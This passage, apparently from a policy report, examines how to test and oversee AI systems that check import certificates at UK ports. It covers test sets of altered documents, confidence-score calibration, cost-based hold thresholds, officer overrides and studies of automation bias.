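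Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by removing the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two officers each flagged 2% of files at random, they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96% of them. Their actual agreement of 98% therefore gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A system that agrees with either officer as well as they agree with each other is not obviously worse than a second officer. If it agrees far more closely with one officer than the other, it may have learned that officer's habits.

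Mistakes that the officer and the system share are harder to find because they produce no disagreement. In another illustrative trial, 100 of 10,000 consignments are non-compliant.

| | System flags | System clears |
|---|---|---|
| Officer flags | 72 | 8 |
| Officer clears | 2 | 18 |

The system catches 72 of the 80 consignments that the officers caught, a sensitivity of 90%. Sending the disagreements to a senior officer barely changes this, because it adds only the two consignments that the system alone caught, giving 74 out of 82, still about 90%. The 18 that both the system and the officers wrongly cleared never reach the senior officer as disagreements. Counting all 100, the system's true sensitivity is 74% and the officers' is 80%, although the officers' appears to be 98% after the review.

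If the system's mistakes had been independent of the officers', it would have caught about 18 of the 20 that they missed, and the 90% estimate would have been right. Shared mistakes are a particular concern at Sevington because the developers built the system to replicate what officers do. A forgery good enough to deceive both the officer and the software also causes a shared mistake.

The random sample of agreements is meant to uncover these cases, but it finds them slowly. The 18 shared misses are spread among roughly 9,400 consignments that both sides cleared. A sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The senior officer could also miss the same forgery. For part of the sample, it is therefore worth obtaining evidence that does not depend on reading the page again, such as confirmation from the issuing authority.

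### A test set of known bad documents

Live traffic rarely contains enough non-compliant papers to measure sensitivity well. The OECD's *SAFE-i24, Automated Inspection at the Border* (2026) describes a system at South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety that automatically reviews food import declarations. The non-compliance rate it reports for document reviews is 0.002%. At that rate, the ministry would have to review about three million declarations to encounter 59 non-compliant ones, which would take more than five years at its 2024 volume.

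That rate depends on what counts as non-compliant, and it cannot include faults that inspectors overlooked. Importers made about 39,000 corrections to declarations in 2023, equal to about 5% of the 792,374 food-related declarations that NutraIngredients' *Cost savings?* (2024) reports for that year. An authority that counts every corrected mistake will have a far higher base rate than one that counts only refusals. Inspection figures give a different rate. Ashford Port Health inspected more than 14,000 consignments of meat and dairy products between January and April 2025, and 12,600 passed. The remaining tenth may include unfinished cases, and the figures cover inspections as a whole rather than document checks.

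If, for illustration, 1% of Sevington's consignments had faulty papers, 59 such consignments would arrive in about six days, but most would probably have common clerical faults. A forged stamp that appears once in 10,000 consignments would take about 20 months to appear 59 times, and officers would have to recognise every one.

The authority can fill this gap with a test set of documents whose faults it already knows. Some are real certificates that officers have refused. Others are copies of valid certificates that staff have altered by removing the seal number, substituting the approval number of an unapproved plant, dating the signature after the lorry's arrival or stamping "cancelled" across the product table. Staff then print, fold and rescan the altered pages, because a clean digital edit could be easier to read than the documents that arrive at the port.

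The test set should also include the unaltered originals, because otherwise a system that flags everything would score 100%. The altered copy and its original have to be run separately, with the system's memory of earlier certificate numbers cleared, or the system may flag the copy as a duplicate without detecting the missing seal number. A flag should count as a catch only if the reason given is the planted fault.

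The supplier should not see the test set, since developers could tune the software to those pages. Officers should read the same documents, mixed with ordinary files and without the answers. Their score measures current accuracy, which Ashford has not published. The score may be too high, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Planting the documents in live work gives a more realistic result.

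The FSA Science Council supports independent testing before deployment and suggests that the tests could use benchmarked synthetic data (artificial examples with known answers). Such a test can show whether the system catches the faults that the test's designers thought of, but not how it handles a new type of fraud. The score also depends on the mix of faults, so a mediocre checker will score well on a set full of easy faults such as missing signatures.

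### How many documents are enough

Suppose the test set contains 59 bad documents and the system catches them all. If its true sensitivity were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%, and a less sensitive system would have a smaller chance. Because these chances are below 5%, the result supports a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence. With 58 documents, the chance would be 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit.

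The rule of three, the rule of thumb used for the 200 blank fields, comes from the same calculation. If a system makes no errors in n cases, the highest error rate p still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 59 documents the rule gives 5.1%, close to the exact answer.

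The number of documents a trial needs rises quickly with the sensitivity the authority wants to establish and the number of misses it will allow.

| Sensitivity supported with 95% confidence | Bad documents if none missed | If one missed | If two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test with 59 documents and no permitted misses also fails good systems, since one with a true sensitivity of 98% would fail about 70% of the time. A larger set that allows one or two misses is fairer, provided the authority fixes the number beforehand. Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. A system with a sensitivity of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing once, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh documents. If the supplier can study the failures and retake the same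 test, a pass is very weak evidence of the system's sensitivity.

The calculation assumes that each document is a separate test. Fifty-nine copies of one certificate with the same missing signature amount to little more than a single test. The result also applies to the set as a whole, not to each type of fault. If only nine of the 59 documents have forged stamps and the system catches all nine, it could still plausibly miss up to 28% of forged stamps.

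The rule of three also limits what a small sample of cleared consignments can show. If a senior officer reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of cleared consignments could still be non-compliant. If 1% of all consignments are non-compliant, a system that cleared every one unread would have the same rate. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the officer would have to read about 3,000 and find no faults.

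### Deciding whether the system is good enough

The workshop's ports group preferred to compare AI with present inspection rather than set a fixed accuracy figure, and the certification group also wanted AI to match or improve on current outcomes. A fixed target can leave more faults undetected. For example, if officers catch 80% of bad documents, a 95% target would rule out a system that catches 90%.

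Officers and the system should be tested on the same documents. In an illustrative test with 200 bad documents, officers catch 170 and the system catches 180. Both catch the same 160, so the officers alone catch 10 and the system alone catches 20. This is only weak evidence that the system is better, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if the two were equally good. Replacing the officers would also mean missing the 10 bad documents that only they caught. If those were all withdrawn certificates, the system's higher total would be a poor reason to replace the officers.

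There is also a case for a fixed minimum, because a system can match officers who perform badly and still be unsafe. Software may also repeat its mistakes more consistently than people do. Two officers may differ over a faint stamp, but a program can miss the same fault every time, and a dishonest trader who discovers this can exploit it on every load. Participants in the ports group warned that people always look for ways to bypass systems. Setting the minimum before the trial also makes it harder for managers to accept a disappointing result after they have paid for the software.

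The abattoir discussion supports this approach. Participants called for performance thresholds before authorisation and for measures of success set in advance for each stage. This does not contradict the ports group, because thresholds can be used to reject poor systems without allowing those that pass to work alone.

An authority should therefore use both tests. The system should do at least as well as officers on the same documents, and it should also meet a fixed minimum detection rate for each fault that could let dangerous goods through. It also needs a limit on wrongful holds, which is easier to test because live traffic contains plenty of compliant consignments. The minimum detection rate should depend on the harm a missed fault could cause, so it should be higher for a withdrawn veterinary certificate than for a misspelt address.

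The contract is a good place for these requirements. Ashford Borough Council's *AI Document Check Solution* (2026) records a tender notice for port health in March and a contract details notice in May. The public summary describes the purchase in one sentence, with no accuracy requirement, although the full notices may contain one.

The authority should also be prepared for the trial to fail. In 2024, Defra, the UK's environment and food department, tested whether import businesses could carry out their own physical and identity checks under the supervision of the Animal and Plant Health Agency. It said at the outset that the pilot might show the idea was not feasible.

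### Introducing the system in stages

A system that does well in trials on printed poultry certificates from Poland may still fail on handwritten fish certificates from elsewhere. The authority can therefore start live use with one product from a few countries and keep everything else in shadow testing. At first, officers continue to read every file in the live group. If the results hold, they can read fewer of the files that the system clears, but they still need to check a random sample.

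South Korea introduced SAFE-i24 in this way. The ministry ran a pilot from November 2022 to September 2023 and began with food additives, which made up only 4.8% of import declarations in 2023. It then added agricultural, livestock and marine products, followed by processed and health functional foods in May 2024. Asia Business Daily's *MFDS Automates Imported Food Document Review Digitally* reports that automatic approval was limited to low-risk foods that importers bring in repeatedly. Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Import Food Reporting 'Electronic Review 24' Expanded* explains that meat was excluded from automatic approval because it requires on-site inspection. The system could still review the documents for meat.

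In 2024, when the ministry opened SAFE-i24 to all imported foods, the system automatically approved 80,158 of 573,937 document reviews (14.0%). People still handled most reviews. The OECD account does not report how many approvals were wrong or how often the system agreed with inspectors. In a survey, 258 of 273 importers rated the system positively, mainly because it saved time, but an importer whose faulty declaration was approved would have no reason to complain.

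SAFE-i24 also has an easier task than a reader of scanned certificates. It applies consistent rules to about 270 items that a computer can judge mechanically, so its results are weak evidence of how an LLM would handle a crumpled certificate in Polish. Similarly, when one port introduces a system in stages, success with repeat imports of additives does not establish that the system is ready for meat.

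Each stage needs separate results for every document type and language, because a system can do well overall and still miss many faults in one category. In an illustrative test, the system catches 294 of 300 faults on printed certificates but only 80 of 100 on handwritten ones, for a combined sensitivity of 93.5%.

Separate results for each combination of document type and language require many more documents. Five document types and six languages make 30 combinations, and testing each with 59 bad documents would take 1,770. Few authorities will have 59 for each of the rarer combinations. They can group similar certificates if the trial provides evidence that the system handles them equally well, and leave the remaining combinations to officers.

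## Confidence scores and the decision to hold, review or clear

A trial measures how often the system is wrong overall, but it does not show which of today's files the system has got wrong. Many document checkers therefore attach a confidence score to each reading or verdict. The authority sets a threshold, and files that score below it go to an officer. This works only if the score measures what the authority thinks it measures, and suppliers use "confidence" for at least five different numbers.

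### Five numbers called confidence

OCR software scores how closely the marks on the page match known characters. A low score on the approval number with a fold through the 3 would be a useful warning. But the score measures only legibility, so the clearly printed number of an unapproved slaughterhouse gets a high score.

An LLM calculates a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. Developers can average the probabilities of the tokens in a value and use the result as a confidence score. An invented seal number can score high, because the score measures only how expected the text was. Kumar (2026) points out in *Beyond Logprobs* that a model can also give high probabilities to a wrong value when it faithfully copies garbled text from a bad scan.

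Some systems ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates "95%" the way it generates any other text, so the figure may not reflect its past accuracy.

Another method is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This catches errors that vary from run to run but misses errors the model repeats every time, such as the seal number copied from the haulier's document.

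A fitted score comes from a separate program that developers train on past readings marked right or wrong. The program's inputs can include the other four numbers, the sharpness of the image, the value's position on the page and whether a second model agrees. Only the fitted score is built from past results, so it also depends on how good those records are.

Confidence scores usually describe how the software read a document, but the authority has to decide about a consignment. The software may give a score of 99% to its finding that the seal field is blank, which makes the certificate defective, and only 40% to its reading of a faded stamp on a lawful certificate. An authority that holds every consignment with a low reading score will mostly delay importers with bad scanners. A verdict on a consignment also depends on many readings, so it is usually less certain than any single one of them.

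The position of a value on the page needs its own score. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) scores the value and its location separately, because either can be right when the other is wrong. If the screen highlights the wrong box, an officer may reject a weight that the software read correctly.

### Checking and correcting the scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the share of readings that turn out to be correct. For example, about 90% of the readings that score 90% should be correct. To check this, staff take past readings for which they know the true values, group them by score and count how many in each group were correct.

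| Score | Readings | Average score | Found right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1,000 | 98% | 920 | 92% |
| 85% to 95% | 500 | 90% | 400 | 80% |
| 70% to 85% | 300 | 78% | 195 | 65% |
| Below 70% | 200 | 55% | 90 | 45% |

The scores are too high in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of readings, is about 8.5 percentage points, and researchers call this the expected calibration error. The simplest correction replaces each score with the share of readings in its group that were found to be correct, so a future reading that scores 98% is shown as 92%. Isotonic regression, a common refinement, fits a rising curve to the data instead of using fixed groups.

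Staff should test the correction on cases they did not use to make it. Small groups make the results uncertain. With only 200 readings in the lowest group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 52%. Averages can also mislead. Suppose readings that score 90% are right 96% of the time on printed certificates and 66% of the time on handwritten ones, and a fifth of the certificates are handwritten. The combined figure is 90%, so the score looks perfect even though it is far too high for handwritten certificates.

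A score can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose which readings to check. For example, about 80% of the readings in the table are right, so a program that gave every one a score of 80% would be almost perfectly calibrated. The score also has to rank right readings above wrong ones, and recalibration does little to improve that ranking. In Kumar's test, recalibration cut the calibration error of a fitted score from 0.199 to 0.034, but how well the score separated right from wrong readings hardly changed.

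### How well the scores work on documents

Researchers often measure that ability with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models at the Singapore bank OCBC on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 267 invoice fields.

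| Score | AUROC in the OCBC tests | AUROC in the Perfios test |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | not reported | 0.705 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.550–0.736 | 0.692 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.544–0.728 | 0.744 |
| Fitted score | 0.908–0.996 | 0.928 |

The models' own scores are weak in both studies, and five runs are not much better than one stated percentage. Jin and colleagues explain that many errors are systematic, so the model repeats them. In one example, a model mistook the page's print time for the date of issue, with a stated confidence of about 94%. The fitted score for the same reading was 8%. A document checker could make the same mistake with the date of the veterinarian's signature.

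The choice of confidence score has a large effect on workload. When Jin and colleagues limited errors among automatically accepted fields to 10%, they could accept at most 7% of fields using the models' own scores, but 49% to 72% using a fitted score that also compared the two models. With a 5% limit, the share accepted using the fitted score fell to 28% for real invoices. Even a 5% error rate would be far too high for slaughterhouse numbers.

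Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields with the highest fitted scores. That is about two errors in 214 fields, so the true error rate could be nearly 3%. Kumar is also the sole author and works at a company that sells this kind of software.

A reading with a low score can still be more likely right than wrong. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which deals with clinical trial plans, human reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest scores and all 24 items picked at random from the rest. This is only weak evidence that the score works, because with so few cases all five errors would fall in the low-scoring group about 9% of the time by chance.

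Stated confidence is unreliable in other tasks too. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), language models rated scientific papers and gave confidence figures of 0.7 to 1.0 whether their ratings were accurate or 8 to 10 points too high. The models stated higher confidence when given the full text instead of the abstract, but still made substantial errors.

The extraction results are mainly about misreadings. Harikrishnan and colleagues had too few invented values in their data to study them. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a score would catch a seal number an LLM invented for an empty field.

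### Accepting readings at a stated error rate

Conformal methods use past cases to decide when a system should answer and when it should abstain, with a statistical guarantee on the result. Jin and colleagues use a version called Learn-Then-Test. The authority first chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among readings that no officer checks, for example 1%, and how sure it wants to be of staying below that rate, for example 95%. It then tries a list of thresholds, from the strictest down, on readings with known answers that the developers did not use to build the score.

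| Threshold | Readings accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| 0.90 | 1,400 | 11 | 0.79% | 1.30% |

The authority stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the one before it, which is 0.95 here. The 0.90 threshold fails even though fewer than 1% of its readings were wrong, because the true error rate could be as high as 1.3%. If a reading scores below 0.95, the system abstains and an officer reads the field.

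The guarantee holds however the model works, provided that new cases come from the same mix as the test cases and the known answers are correct. A new certificate template, a different scanner or a trader who has learned which papers get through can break the first condition. The 1% is an average over everything the system accepts, so handwritten certificates could have a much higher error rate without breaking the guarantee.

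Strict limits also send a lot of work back to people. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports that a conformal filter for AI descriptions of images had to withhold more than 80% of claims to guarantee a hallucination rate below 5%. It proposes gathering more evidence from the image before abstaining. A port could similarly request a better scan or run a second reader before calling an officer.

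### Deriving the threshold from costs

A limit on reading errors does not settle what to do with the consignment. For that, the authority needs the probability p that the consignment is non-compliant, the cost H of holding a compliant one and the cost M of missing a non-compliant one. Holding costs (1 − p) × H on average, and clearing costs p × M. Holding is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × H

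which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + M)

With illustrative costs of £500 for a wrongful hold and £50,000 for a miss, the authority should hold a consignment when the probability that it is unlawful exceeds 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%. It should therefore hold even a consignment that is 98% likely to be lawful.

About 85% of the 585 flags in the earlier example were wrong, but at these costs the 495 wrongful holds come to £247,500, while the 90 catches prevent £4.5 million of harm. If a miss cost only £2,000, the threshold would be 20%, so flags that are right about 15% of the time would not justify a hold.

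The threshold should therefore vary with the goods and the fault. If the load is chilled and a wrongful hold costs £5,000, the threshold rises to about 9%. If a wrongful hold costs £500 and the suspected fault is a misspelt address that would do £200 of harm, the threshold is 71%. The cost of a miss is the hardest figure to estimate, especially for an animal disease that might or might not spread. Importers pay for most wrongful holds, while farmers and consumers suffer most of the harm from misses, so an authority that counts only its own expenses will set the wrong threshold.

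A 1% threshold requires a very precise score. Among 1,000 past consignments, the difference between a 0.5% and a 1.5% chance of non-compliance is only ten cases. The score also depends on the mix of cases used to fit it. If developers fitted it on a set in which half the documents were faulty, but 1% are faulty in live traffic, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 1%.

### Clear, review or hold

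Instead of clearing or holding a consignment outright, an authority can have an officer read the papers. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer that works this way. Its software scores each purchase for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves those below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%), and human analysts decide most of the rest. The retailer's rules also send some purchases to analysts whatever their score.

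For a port, suppose that reading a file costs £20 and that officers catch 80% of the non-compliant consignments they read, without ever stopping a compliant one. Suppose also that a hold leads to a full check that finds any fault. With the same £500 and £50,000 as before, the average costs are:

- clear: p × £50,000
- review: £20 + p × 0.2 × £50,000
- hold: (1 − p) × £500

Clearing is cheapest when p is below 0.05%, holding is cheapest above about 4.6%, and review is cheapest in between. The threshold for holding depends heavily on the officers' accuracy. If they caught every fault, holding would be cheapest only above 96%. An authority that has never measured its officers' accuracy therefore cannot set this threshold properly, however good its software is.

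The lower threshold is also hard to meet, since 0.05% is one consignment in 2,000. To support a rate that low, the authority would need to examine about 6,000 cleared consignments and find no faults, by the rule of three.

If a key field has a low reading score, the file should go to review before any of these calculations, because the estimate of p may rest on a wrong value. A missing certificate should lead to a hold under a fixed rule, without using a score. For rules that people interpret differently, the certification group at the FSA Science Council's workshop suggested that AI should either defer to humans or use confidence thresholds. Deferring is safer, because a high score does not show which interpretation is correct.

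### When there are too few officers

A different threshold is needed when there are too few staff. In this illustrative month, the system sorts 10,000 consignments into four groups. The last column gives the average harm an officer prevents by reading one file, assuming the same costs and 80% detection rate as before.

| Probability of non-compliance | Consignments | Non-compliant | Harm prevented per file read |
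|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | £8,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | £2,000 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | £800 |
| 0.24% | 8,400 | 20 | £95 |

At £20 a file, every group is worth reading. If the officers have time for only 1,600 files, they should start with the highest-risk groups, and the system will clear the other 8,400 files unread. This raises the working threshold from 0.05% to somewhere between 0.24% and 2%. Holding more loads would not help, because an officer still has to deal with each one before it can leave.

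The authority should record both thresholds so that nobody mistakes a limit set by staffing for a judgement about safety. In this example, reading the last group would cost £168,000 and catch about 16 more non-compliant consignments, which would otherwise do £800,000 of harm. Managers can use that comparison to argue for more officers. When possible faults differ in seriousness, officers should rank files by the probability of a fault multiplied by the harm it would cause.

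### Whether officers decide better with a score

For files in the review group, the screen can show the officer the score alone, the score with reasons, or neither. Workshop participants asked for both scores and reasons, but experiments only weakly support showing both.

The closest comparison is between two experiments on real purchases at the online retailer, both with the same three professional fraud analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and let the analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. In both experiments, the reasons were lists of the six details that had most influenced the score.

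| Shown to analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s |
| Data, score and reasons | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s |

Analysts worked faster with the score in both experiments, but their accuracy fell in 2021 and rose in 2022. The 2022 gain came from rejecting fewer honest purchases; analysts caught about 49% of the fraud with or without the score. The same result at a port would mean fewer wrongful holds but as many missed consignments.

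Giving reasons with the score did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone in either experiment. In 2022 the analysts caught 38% to 41% of the fraud with reasons, although the drop from 49% was not statistically significant. They still felt sure of more of their decisions with reasons (27% to 36%) than with the score alone (24%). Performance was similar when the reasons were based on irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The sample was very small, at three people. They went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences.

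Studies with more participants also found little benefit from extra information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions and an AI's answers, with uncertainty shown for the whole answer, each reasoning step or individual words. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and marking uncertain steps made them check fewer outside sources. An import screen that colours doubtful characters could have similar effects if officers assume that uncoloured characters are safe to accept.

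Badly calibrated confidence scores do measurable harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's average confidence score was 80% instead of 70%, participants accepted 41% of its wrong answers rather than 28%, and only 26% of participants noticed that the scores were too high. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. Most then recognised the problem but also rejected more good advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly. Correcting the scores is therefore better than warning officers about them.

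### New forms and good forgeries

Confidence scores become unreliable on types of document they were not fitted on. Harikrishnan and colleagues fitted a score on two collections of business documents, where its AUROC was 0.940. On two unfamiliar types of form, the AUROC fell to 0.611 and 0.783. On one of these, a shareholder notice, readings that scored at least 90% were right only 82% of the time, compared with 77% for all readings.

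A small amount of local data can help. When the researchers refitted the score for a value's location with about 120 hand-labelled fields from each of two new forms, its AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. An authority that receives a new certificate model should therefore send every copy to officers until it has enough checked examples to set a threshold. The system first has to detect that the form is new, which may be difficult if the exporting country has only added a line to the old one.

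Skilled forgeries are a harder problem because they score well. A fitted reading score is higher when the print is sharp, the layout is familiar and the readers agree, and a good forgery meets all three conditions. A compliance score fitted to past records also reflects the officers' mistakes, including any forgeries they accepted. Correcting those records requires the results of full checks on randomly chosen consignments.

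A high score can also lead an officer to shorten the only human examination a file gets. In a breast cancer diagnosis experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that people took longer and agreed with the AI less when it displayed low confidence. That caution is useful, but it also means that a forged certificate with a score of 99% is likely to get a shorter look. An authority could use the score to choose which files officers read without showing it to them. The fraud analysts worked without the score when they saw only the purchase data, and they were more accurate than with it in 2021 but less accurate in 2022.

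## How officers challenge a result, and what makes them accept a wrong one

Whether or not the screen shows a score, an officer who thinks the system is wrong needs a way to object, and someone has to act on the objection. The officer can override the result to decide what happens to the load, or challenge it to record an objection and ask someone to find out why the system went wrong.

Sometimes an officer needs to override a flag or challenge it, but not both. If the weights differ because the Polish exporter rounded them, the officer can override the flag without challenging it, since the software read both pages correctly. If the seal number is missing but the software stopped the load because it misread the approval number, the officer should keep the hold but challenge the reading.

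### From objection to correction

When the software reads 801 for 301 on the folded certificate, the officer marks the approval number rather than the whole file, so that whoever investigates knows which value was wrong. The officer then picks a reason from a short list. It helps if the list uses the same causes as the trial (misreading, invented value, bad match, misapplied rule) and adds "the system missed something" and a free-text box.

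The screen then shows the evidence: the image of the number, the text the OCR software produced, and the rule the system applied, with its date. The FSA Science Council reports that the certification group at the 2025 workshop wanted users to be able to request supporting evidence as well as flag an output, and suggested ways to escalate disputed results.

In this case the officer can decide alone. They type 301, the program finds the plant on the approved list, and the flag disappears. If the digit is unreadable or the doubt is about a rule, the officer passes the file to a senior colleague. The deadline depends on the goods, because chilled meat needs a decision sooner than a weekly meeting would allow.

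The team that maintains the system later tells the officer whether it confirmed the error, rejected the challenge or could not reproduce the problem. This step is easy to leave out, but officers who never hear back have little reason to keep reporting errors.

A confirmed error may affect other consignments. A misreading caused by a fold in the paper affects only that document, but if a new certificate template prints the gross weight where the net weight used to be, every pending file on that template is suspect, including those the system has cleared. The program should send these files back to officers to decide, because applying a mistaken correction automatically to 200 files would repeat the mistake in each one.

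### Who may challenge and who may override

Anyone who handles a load should be able to challenge a result, including the staff who open the trailer, because they find problems that the papers didn't show. The certification group suggested role-based permissions, which matter more for overrides than for challenges. Only people who could have made a decision without the system should be able to override it. For meat, the official veterinarian makes the final decision, so a port health officer can correct 801 to 301 but can't release the chicken by doing so. A trainee could challenge a result but not override it.

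Overriding the system to release a load is riskier than overriding it to stop one. If the system has stopped a consignment because its certificate was withdrawn, it is reasonable to require a second signature to release it, which also makes bribery harder. An officer who distrusts a cleared file should be able to stop the consignment alone, since a full check can soon correct a mistaken stop.

Somebody also has to verify corrections before developers use them to retrain the system. In the earlier illustrative example, the system flagged 585 of 10,000 consignments, and 90 of those flags were right. If officers recognise 80% of the 90 non-compliant loads and release all the other flagged consignments, they will override the 495 wrongful holds but also 18 correct flags. Only 3.5% of the overrides would be wrong, but those 18 consignments are a fifth of the faulty ones the system caught, and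 retraining on them would teach it to clear similar papers.

A senior officer should compare each correction with the page, or with the issuing authority's record if there is one. After retraining, the team should run the new version on the test set of known bad documents before using it on live files.

### Why challenges mostly undo wrongful holds

Officers see the 585 flagged files because each one stops a lorry. The 10 missed consignments are among 9,415 cleared files that perhaps nobody opens. A challenge button therefore produces hundreds of reports that the system is too strict and almost none that it is too lenient. If developers tune the system to reduce challenges, they will probably make it more lenient. Missed consignments will then rise while challenges fall, and managers may mistake the fall in challenges for an improvement.

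Some misses come to light when staff find the wrong product during a physical check, a laboratory reports contamination, or another authority discovers that a certificate was forged. Each finding should enter the system as a challenge to the original clearance. Other misses will stay hidden unless officers also examine cleared files chosen at random.

A flagged file can also contain a second fault. Suppose an officer finds that a weight discrepancy was only a misreading and releases the chicken without checking the seal number, which the LLM copied from the haulier's document into an empty field. The authority can reduce this risk by requiring officers to check a few critical fields against the page before closing any flag.

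### How people respond to wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes, in its review of earlier research, two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when an officer accepts an invented seal number. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the system did not flag, as when an officer doesn't notice the word "cancelled" across a certificate because the screen shows no warning.

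*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
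|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The effect was smaller in a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If officers misjudged 20% of difficult files without help (an illustrative figure), the same increase would raise that to about 25%. The two results differ partly because the radiologists' table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

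Language models have a similar effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested whether wrong suggestions from ChatGPT harmed diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI and could choose whether to consult the model on six invented cases. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The training did not make the doctors immune to the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

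People also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources, 50 in total. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it and also outperformed those who had it. A later trial found a modest improvement, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that the benefits are larger when doctors also receive AI training.

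At a port, an officer who dismisses a correct flag is neglecting good advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop relying on a system. If about 85% of flags are wrong, as in the illustrative example, officers will learn from experience to expect a flag to be wrong, and can easily dismiss the 90 correct ones too. Reducing wrongful holds may therefore also reduce missed consignments.

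Other results are more encouraging. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a chatbot that helped Los Angeles caseworkers answer questions about public benefits. It improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, and most on the hardest cases, but they tended to use it less over time. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Together with the mammogram results, this suggests that a system's output, whether right or wrong, affects the accuracy of junior officers most.

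Port officers may also resist wrong advice better than many experimental subjects. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was strongest among online workers with no stake in their tasks, and much weaker among experts doing realistic work. But the radiologists were professionals too, and they came to trust the suggestions after ten correct ones. An officer may see thousands of correct results before the first dangerous error. The FSA Science Council treats the question as open for food safety, and recommends behavioural research on over-reliance and misplaced trust.

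### Why people miss rare faults

A good document checker also makes the officers' remaining work harder, because the better it becomes, the rarer the faults it leaves for them to find. In the illustrative example, an officer finds one faulty consignment in every 100 before the system arrives. Among the files the system has cleared, only about one in 940 is faulty.

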